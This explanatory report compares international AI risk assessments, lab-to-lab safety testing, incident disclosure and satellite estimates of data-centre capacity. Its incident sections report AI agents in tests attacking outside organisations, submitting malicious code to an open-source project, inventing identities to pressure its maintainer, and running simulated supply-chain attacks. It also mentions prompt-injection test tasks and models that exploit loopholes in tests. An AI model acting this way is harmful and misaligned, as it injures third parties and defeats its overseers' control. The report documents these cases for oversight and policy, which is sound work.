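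An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*. It works roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on what the assessment will cover and nominate scientists to write it.
2. The authors assess published research, mostly peer-reviewed, and write long chapters. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts.
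3. The authors condense the chapters into a summary for policymakers.
4. Delegates of the 195 member governments go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. The authors attend, so that the wording stays consistent with their chapters.

The authors' draft at the 1995 Madrid meeting described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Oil-exporting countries, led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, resisted, and after a long argument the meeting settled on "discernible". *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a post on the website of the OECD's AI observatory, calls the resulting sentence historic.

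Governments could not easily disown the text, because their own delegates had approved it. It also gave rivals a common starting point for negotiations. The first IPCC report appeared in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention in 1992.

Scientists in the IPCC gave up speed, sole control over the pages most people read, and the freedom to recommend policy. The IPCC can describe what 2°C of warming would do, but governments decide whether to accept that warming. Pouget and colleagues add that critics accuse the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

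### How the International AI Safety Report works

The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Bengio agreed to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second edition in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

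More than 30 people write the report. They send early drafts to outside specialists, then a combined draft to senior researchers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text. A government's nominee can therefore object to a sentence but cannot block it. In a short published dissent, Ireland's nominee described the general tone of the interim version as "excessively negative".

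In its membership notice for the *International AI Safety Report*, the British government also asks nominees to share and promote the findings in their own countries. This is a weaker substitute for IPCC-style government approval, since the nominees' governments have not endorsed the findings.

Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, run the secretariat. Pouget and colleagues point out that Britain set the original procedures alone. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. The published list includes China but not the United States, though it may be incomplete. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the draft, but no Chinese AI developer appears among the industry reviewers.

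The International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, makes no policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for governments with very different policies to send people to the same panel. It also separates the report from Bengio's own campaigning, which includes the red lines he signed in Beijing. The separation is incomplete because the choice of risks to cover can also influence policy. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition left these out to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable general-purpose systems.

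### What the 2026 edition could not establish

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, but may allow preventable harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, and that evidence varied greatly between risks.

| Risk | What the evidence showed | What remained uncertain |
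|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake intimate images | Many documented cases | How common and how severe they are |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-written content can persuade people as well as human writing | How far real-world use will spread |
| Cyberattacks | In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological weapons | Several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices | How much practical obstacles still stop those novices |
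| Loss of control | Models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | Whether tests miss dangerous abilities |
| Job losses | No effect on overall employment, but signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations | How large the eventual effect will be |

Some of these gaps are harder to close than others. Better crime statistics would show how common AI scams are, but researchers have to rely on laboratory studies and theory to assess loss of control because the most serious cases have not happened.

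Testing is a problem for every risk in the table. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. Reviewing more published papers would not solve either problem.

### Can an annual report keep up?

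The report's leaders decided in 2025 that one edition a year was too slow. They published the first Key Update, a short report on recent developments, in October and a second in November. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they wanted to give policymakers timely evidence without lowering the report's standards.

A rough calculation shows the difficulty. One study found that the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Over a year this would make the tasks longer by a factor of

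2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 at the slower rate, or 2^(12/4) = 8 at the faster one

Even at the slower rate, a doubling every seven months, the increase over a six-year IPCC cycle would be 2^(72/7), or more than a thousandfold. Climate scientists can take six years over an assessment because most of their older findings are still useful when they finish, but an AI assessment that took as long would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

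### Forty experts at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by consensus in August 2025. An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of the applicants, balancing expertise, region and gender, with no more than two from any country. The United States, China and Germany each have two members. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

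The consensus had broken down by the time of the appointments. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 proposed members, and the Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it believed that the Russian member had close links to state institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote, which does not necessarily mean that they objected. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe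 and Asia voted in favour.

On 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report. The report covered many more topics than the *International AI Safety Report* did, including education, farming, children's rights and the poor performance of AI in most languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess frontier AI.

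The panel's list of evidence gaps was broader too. The panel could not say whether the time people save on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive. It counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence about whether they work. The General Assembly had barred it from studying military AI, so it did not assess autonomous weapons.

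Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at a new UN forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The next annual report will be the first comprehensive assessment by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

The panel can also publish short thematic briefs at any time. Its first appeared on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and examined what the attack revealed about loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three factors: an AI system with a goal its developers did not want, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that let it do so. The panel's immediate lesson was that people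 had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

Bengio leads both assessments, but they define loss of control differently. The February edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defined it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged that current systems could not yet cause this. The July attack does not meet that definition, because people stopped it. The UN panel's definition requires only that humans cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop a system. By that standard, OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for several days. A minister who compared the two documents might think the scientists had changed their minds about the danger, even though part of the difference comes from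 the definitions.

### How independent is the UN panel?

Governments argued over how much influence they should have on the UN's AI panel before it existed. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* includes an account by Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries. His bloc wanted governments to have some administrative influence over the panel and a larger role in nominating experts, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel should set its own rules. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, the British representative urged them to agree on how to handle evidence and disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

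Critics say the UN's scientific panel on AI has not done enough to show that it is independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Members have to disclose their interests, but the preliminary report did not include their declarations. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology company.

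Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel handled disagreement. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but the preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell who disagreed about what. This matters more for AI than it would in a settled field, because a minister needs to know whether 38 of the 40 members support a warning or only 22.

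Their suspicion of government interference has less support. They found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they can in an IPCC summary. The UN states that the findings need no UN review or approval, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. These are only written assurances, but no evidence has emerged that anyone broke them. Dignum disclosed that she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

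Salvaggio (2026) makes a different criticism in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, arguing that the panel's definition of AI is so neutral that it leaves out the people who design and train the systems. The panel names design and deployment decisions as primary drivers of harm in one passage, so the omission looks more like a compromise among 40 people than an attempt to protect companies. It still shows that a committee can weaken a text without any government taking part.

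### Should there be one assessment or two?

Pouget and colleagues argued in August 2024, before the UN panel existed, that no single body could do the whole job. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Governments are more likely to accept an assessment if many of them help to write it and if it covers what they care about, which for many countries means AI's benefits as much as its dangers.
2. More participants and more subjects make the work slower and give governments more to disagree about.
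3. Risks from the most advanced AI change quickly and are technically difficult, so an assessment of them needs a small, expert and independent team.
4. One organisation that tried to do both would probably do both badly.

They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. Another organisation would publish an independent report on advanced AI at least once a year, and the UN could draw on it.

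Three hosts were considered for the independent report. The AI safety institutes had the closest links to developers but came from a small group of mostly wealthy, friendly countries. The OECD had long experience of producing annual expert reports, but China was unlikely to join as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations, was more inclusive but had less secure funding. None of them has taken over, and Britain still helps to run the *International AI Safety Report*.

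The UN departed from the other half of the plan by choosing a panel of independent experts who report every year. This is close to the advice in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a paper from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, which recommended that the panel's work be timely and "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden". The Oxford group had also co-hosted the workshop that led to the Pouget paper.

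| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of non-military AI |
| Governments' role | Set the scope, comment, approve the summary | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members |
| Final say on the text | Governments on the summary, scientists on the chapters | Chair and writers | The 40 members |
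| Usual interval | Five to seven years | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |
| Recommends policy? | No | No | No |

Two independent assessments now exist, and the same person has a leading role in both. There is no assessment that governments approve line by line. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. This overlap makes coordination easier, but it also makes agreement between the two bodies weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

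### Is government approval worth the delay?

Pouget and colleagues predicted that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the discussion of AI risks and still fail to win the political support that government involvement brings. The first part has not held up well. The panel published a detailed brief on loss of control within its first year, and Tucker and colleagues complain that it pays too much attention to frontier AI and catastrophe. The second part is harder to judge. Russia and China voted for the panel's 40 members, but it is much easier for a government to approve a list of members than to accept a statement about its own AI industry.

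Line-by-line approval by governments might not have won over the United States, because its stated objection was that the UN should not assess AI at all. Approval also doesn't guarantee lasting support. American delegates had helped to approve the IPCC's summaries since 1990, but in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the panel.

Working quickly also has disadvantages. Oweke points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released its September brief in an unedited version. Long review cycles give scientists from countries with few AI researchers time to take part. China's representative asked the panel to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development, which is harder to do in a few months of online meetings.

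Fast, independent assessment is better suited to risks from frontier AI, because a government-approved text would be out of date before anyone could use it. Government approval makes more sense for questions whose answers change slowly, such as which countries lack the computing power and skills to use AI safely. Governments could also approve a short list of findings each year without negotiating the whole summary. This would require less of them than the IPCC process does, but it would still show which governments accept which facts.

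Neither design solves the problem that only companies hold some of the evidence. The IPCC relies mainly on public research, whereas AI developers own much of the data on what their models can do and how people use them. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for relying heavily on developers' figures after warning that developers test their own systems. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries, possibly the AI safety institutes, could collect confidential data from companies and remove commercial secrets before passing it on. Until such a system exists, both assessments depend on what developers and institutes choose to share.

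## What do laboratories and institutes share about AI tests and incidents?

Developers and AI safety institutes already exchange some of the evidence that outsiders cannot collect, such as the full record of what a model did during a dangerous test. Sharing is difficult because most useful information about AI safety could also help a competitor or an attacker.

| What they share | Why others want it | What it can leak |
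|---|---|---|
| Test methods | To repeat and improve the test | Ways to get more out of a model, and test questions that end up in training data |
| Test results | To learn which dangers to look for | How advanced a model is and where its safeguards are weak |
| Incident reports | To prevent the same failure | Victims' data, unrepaired flaws and trade secrets |
| Threat information | To recognise the same attacker or trick | Customer data, and how a company detects attacks |
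| Model access | To check a developer's claims | The model's abilities, which a rival can partly copy by training on its answers |

The risk is least obvious for test methods. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers have to bring out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to think step by step. This greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products.

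### Three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU as members. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Led by | Subject | Models tested |
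|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | General knowledge, invented answers, skill in several languages | Llama 3.1 405B |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Safety in ten languages | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B |
| July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (cyberattacks) | Safety and hacking skills of AI agents | For fraud and leaks, one large closed model and one smaller open-weight model, both unnamed |

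Such a network is well suited to testing models in different languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, and few institutes have staff who can check more than a handful of languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second exercise as an attempt to build a shared way of testing models across many languages.

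The third exercise was the most ambitious because agents act as well as answer. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the fraud and data-leak tests worked:

1. The participants chose 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, mostly from public collections. They rewrote questions as instructions, so that "how can I do this" became "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks.
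2. The institutes translated the tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results.
3. Singapore ran the tests with its own software, called Moonshot. The agents' tools only simulated actions such as sending money, so nobody could come to harm.
4. Two other AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely.
5. People judged the same records, and the participants counted how often the AI judges disagreed with them.

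Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to steal the user's data. A third type contained an ordinary trap, such as a request to post several messages, one of which included a password.

### Would two laboratories get the same result?

In the first exercise, institutes in three countries tested the same model and reported that seemingly minor differences in method could change the scores. The third exercise provides less evidence of this because Singapore ran the fraud and leak tests for everyone, although France and South Korea also tried their own variations. The cybersecurity tests came closer to a comparison between laboratories. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

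Seah and colleagues focused more on problems of method than on the models' scores. One problem was that in some of the public collections, a language model made up the simulated tools' responses, so an agent could get a different answer if it repeated a request. The participants instead wrote tools with fixed responses so that they could compare languages fairly.

Pass rates also depend on scoring rules. The network counted a refusal as a failure if the user's request was harmless. If an agent safely completes 30 of 50 harmless tasks, refuses 10, and does something dangerous in the other 10, its pass rate is 60% under the network's rule. A laboratory that counts every refusal as safe would report 80%.

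The choice of judge can also change the result. One of the two AI judges officially supported only English, yet it assessed agents working in eight other languages. A laboratory that relied on it alone might wrongly conclude that an agent was dangerous because the judge had assessed it poorly.

Even two laboratories with identical methods would get somewhat different scores, because models don't always answer in the same way. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing each of the 79 fraud tasks, and two laboratories each run the set once. In 95% of such comparisons, their pass rates would differ by no more than

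1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 79) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percentage points. The real gap would usually be smaller, since an agent passes some tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time. If each laboratory ran the set ten times, the figure would fall to about five points.

The exercises have therefore done more to explain why laboratories disagree than to show that they agree. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of its experience into written guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which includes a step for debugging a test. The advice was timely, because that same month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) misconfigured some of the tasks in a test that went badly wrong.

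### Where China stands

China is not a founding member of the network and took part in none of the three exercises, so the institutes tested models in Mandarin without a Chinese institute. Chinese organisations set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

The United States, a founding member, helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third. The two countries with the most frontier developers were therefore both missing from the later tests.

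Chinese and foreign experts work together elsewhere. Casper and Mindermann's 2026 Singapore Consensus lists contributors from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research academy under China's industry ministry, and several of the network's members. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, although most of the Americans' papers have no foreign co-author.

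### Sharing between competitors

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed an information-sharing agreement. The six companies, none of them Chinese, agreed to tell each other about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempted misuse, and new capabilities that could endanger public safety or national security. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so each member gains from an early warning. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies share.

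In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results that August. Each gave the other API access, which lets software send requests to a model, and relaxed some safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

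A competitor has good reason to look hard for faults, and by publishing together, each company gave the other a chance to expose an unfair test. But comparisons between the two sets of models were rough because each company had developed its tests and tools mainly on its own models. The arrangement also depended on goodwill. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety tests.

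In 2026 the two companies tried to make the exchange more formal. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September that they had come close to an agreement. It would have been legally binding, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of that report, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API and promised not to keep the other's data. The agreement would have excluded unreleased models.

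That exclusion would protect trade secrets, but it would also leave out the models that companies are still testing internally. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests with safeguards switched off, and a tester who sees only the public version might never observe the same behaviour. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI was discussing safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the companies had not announced a final agreement by then.

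Independent evaluators have no competing product, but they need the developer's permission to see anything confidential. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought considerable control over what such evaluators may publish. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but a developer with a veto could also suppress an embarrassing result without readers knowing.

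### Who reports incidents, and what goes missing?

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, and its editors decide what to include. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find cases in the news. Bucknall and colleagues point out that such databases rely on news articles and therefore lack incidents that never became public. The number of entries is also a poor measure of how much harm AI causes, because it can rise when journalists become more interested in AI, even if the harm does not increase.

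Confidential reporting can capture more than public reporting. A company may tell a regulator about a near miss that it would never put in a press release, and it can include technical details that would help attackers if published. But other developers may repeat the same mistake because they never heard about it.

| Channel | Who reports | Who sees it | What tends to go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
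| Public databases | Journalists and volunteers | Everyone | Incidents that companies keep private |
| Reports to regulators | Developers | The regulator | Incidents outside the legal definition |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members | Incidents at companies outside the forum |
| Voluntary publication | The developer or tester | Everyone | Whatever the publisher prefers to omit |

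None of these channels helps with an incident that nobody has noticed. Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, before disclosing on 30 July 2026 that its models had attacked three outside organisations. In August its staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed while they were assembling transcripts for the research organisation METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set contained a fourth break-in, from January, so the company had been unaware of it for about seven months.

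Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude was searching for misconduct by other versions of Claude, so an outside check is valuable. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has eight weeks of wide access, which the two sides can extend, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it.

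Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing evidence for an outsider. A legal duty to report would not have revealed the incident sooner, since Anthropic did not yet know about it.

### How the UK institute disclosed its own incident

AISI's test in July 2026 is a more detailed example of disclosure. The institute gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks. To measure their full abilities, it left internet access on and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

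AISI discovered the attack on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI shared what it knew in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who shared | With whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July–4 August | AISI | GitHub, which hosts the project, and other affected parties | The agents' malicious activity |
| 4 August | AISI | The public | An account of the incident and a technical report |
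| August–October | AISI and Anthropic | Selected researchers at both | Transcripts and findings |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic | The public | Two separate analyses |
| From October | AISI | METR | Transcripts and access for an independent review |

The people at risk heard first, so GitHub could remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. A week after the discovery, AISI published figures that others could check. It had run the exercise 122 times, and in ten runs agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

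UK AISI's *Incident Report* also describes the institute's mistakes. The institute had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and had been slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it could not solve the exercise by legitimate means. These admissions are probably more useful to other testers than the description of the attack, because other laboratories had similar practices.

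Anthropic responded publicly the same day. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise to work with AISI while carrying out its own investigation.

The full transcripts contained details of real people and attempts to attack them, so the two organisations then agreed that a few researchers on each side could read everything, while a larger group could read versions without the sensitive information. The excerpts published in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) use placeholders for the names of the maintainer and other users and for the code name of the test network.

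The October reports complement each other. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, concentrated on the worst run, then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether others would do the same, and many did. Anthropic's count of nine is consistent with AISI's August figure of ten runs because the other run involved OpenAI's model.

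The two teams did separate analyses but discussed their findings as they worked, so the analyses were not fully independent. AISI also needs developers' cooperation to test their next models, which gives it some reason to be tactful. METR's review should help with both problems, as long as METR is free to publish what it finds.

Within two months, one incident had led to a new test for the same behaviour in a competitor's model. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI checked whether the model would attack outsiders during a simulated exercise. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported on 28 September that Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

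### What can rivals safely share?

AISI and Anthropic come from friendly countries and already had a working relationship. Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research would be reasonable for rivals such as the United States and China. They consider four areas:

- verification methods, such as ways to check how much computing power a developer used to train a model
- protocols, meaning agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident
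- infrastructure, meaning shared software or computers for safety research
- evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do and how safely they behave

For each area, they judge the risk that cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage or misuse.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposed secrets | Opportunity for harm |
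|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the easiest areas for rivals to cooperate on, but they don't rule out the other two. Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Verification is slightly riskier, since an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security, or a partner might hide a flaw in the checking software and use it to fake compliance. Developing that software in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would reduce the danger.

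Sharing infrastructure is riskier because a computer cluster built for safety research can also be used to train dangerous models. The risk of sharing evaluations depends heavily on what they test. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon may require expert knowledge that governments keep secret, while testing for biased or false answers doesn't. By this reasoning, a Chinese institute could join an exercise on fraud or data leaks fairly safely, but a joint test of hacking skills would be harder to arrange.

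These ratings are the writers' judgements, not measurements. They cover only the risks of cooperation, so an area with a low rating may be safe but not very useful. Several of the writers have helped organise or taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and favour cooperation with China, although they list the dangers in detail.

### Does safety research also make AI more capable?

Safety research has a history of improving products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human wishes, and it also made chatbots far more useful. A government might reasonably fear that joint safety research would give a rival the next such improvement.

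Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish two concerns. If a discovery makes everyone's AI more capable, no country gains on another, but dangerous systems may arrive sooner for all of them. If it mainly helps the country that is behind, the leader loses part of its advantage. The first concern could be a reason not to do the research even alone, so only the second is specific to working with a rival.

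Their ratings do not fully answer the objection, which applies most strongly to research that the four areas leave out. That research develops new ways to train models to behave well, as the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback did. The analysis shows that rivals can choose subjects that mostly avoid the problem, but it does not show that safety research in general is harmless to share. Evaluations are an intermediate case, because elicitation can improve a product and a hard test gives developers a target.

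The objection applies much less to incident reports. A Chinese developer that read AISI's August report could learn to restrict its agents' internet access and monitor tests as they run. Neither measure would make its models more intelligent. But AISI had good reason to limit who could read the full transcripts, because they show how an agent tried to disguise malicious code and deceive people.

Better safety could still help a rival commercially. Casper and Mindermann note that worries about reliability and security are holding back the use of AI agents, so a company that learns to prevent incidents may sell more agents. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the United States accepted a comparable trade-off in the early 1960s by giving the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks made Soviet weapons safer to keep, but an accidental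 nuclear explosion would have endangered both countries. The early designs were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

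## What can outsiders monitor in AI development without a treaty?

Joint tests and incident reports contain only what a laboratory or institute chooses to share. Outsiders can also collect some evidence without asking. They can estimate computing capacity fairly well, because data centers are huge and give off a lot of heat. They can test a model's capabilities once they can use it. But they can learn how a laboratory trains and supervises its models only if somebody inside lets them in or tells them.

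### Estimating a data centre from its fans

Developers usually train frontier AI on thousands of specialised chips, which turn almost all their electricity into heat. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that the cooling equipment is so large that a big data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how its staff estimate what is inside:

1. They find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. An AI data centre has cooling units outside, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish it from a warehouse.
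2. They buy sharper images and count the cooling units and the fans on each one.
3. They convert the fans' number and size into cooling capacity, using a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. After an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies, this gives the IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computers.
4. They compare the result with company statements and permits. Backup diesel generators usually need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives their number and size.
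5. They work out which chips the owner probably had at the time, and divide the IT power by what each chip and its share of the server need.
6. They express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would match its performance.

For a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's staff counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI believes that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has also made larger mistakes, such as first estimating an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin after confusing two types of cooling unit.

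Some sites are harder to assess. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, and many countries publish fewer permits than the United States. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Another group would also struggle to repeat the work exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images.

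### Colossus 2 and Horinger

Epoch AI's method also works in a country that has not invited inspectors. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied it to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, which left four buildings with an IT capacity of 286 megawatts.

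Analysts then had to work out which buildings were running. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. Using these traces and other clues, such as water vapour above a tower and cars parked outside, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the first building started running in June 2025, the second in May 2026 and the third in August 2026. Together the three have 170 megawatts.

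Cottier and Bye used Huawei's estimated chip sales to calculate that the three buildings hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Their 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. Even so, Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, is clearly bigger, with about 14 times Horinger's capacity by their estimate. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November, puts the Tennessee site's capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would make Horinger about 5.5% of its size.

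According to Epoch AI, the world's largest known AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in early August 2024, roughly what Horinger has now. The record has since doubled about every seven months.

An estimate of capacity does not show who uses the chips or what they use them for. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its share without something like customer checks, which would require cloud companies to identify whoever rents their chips.

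### How much training could a site do?

Anyone who knows a site's power can estimate the largest training run it could complete in a given time:

training operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

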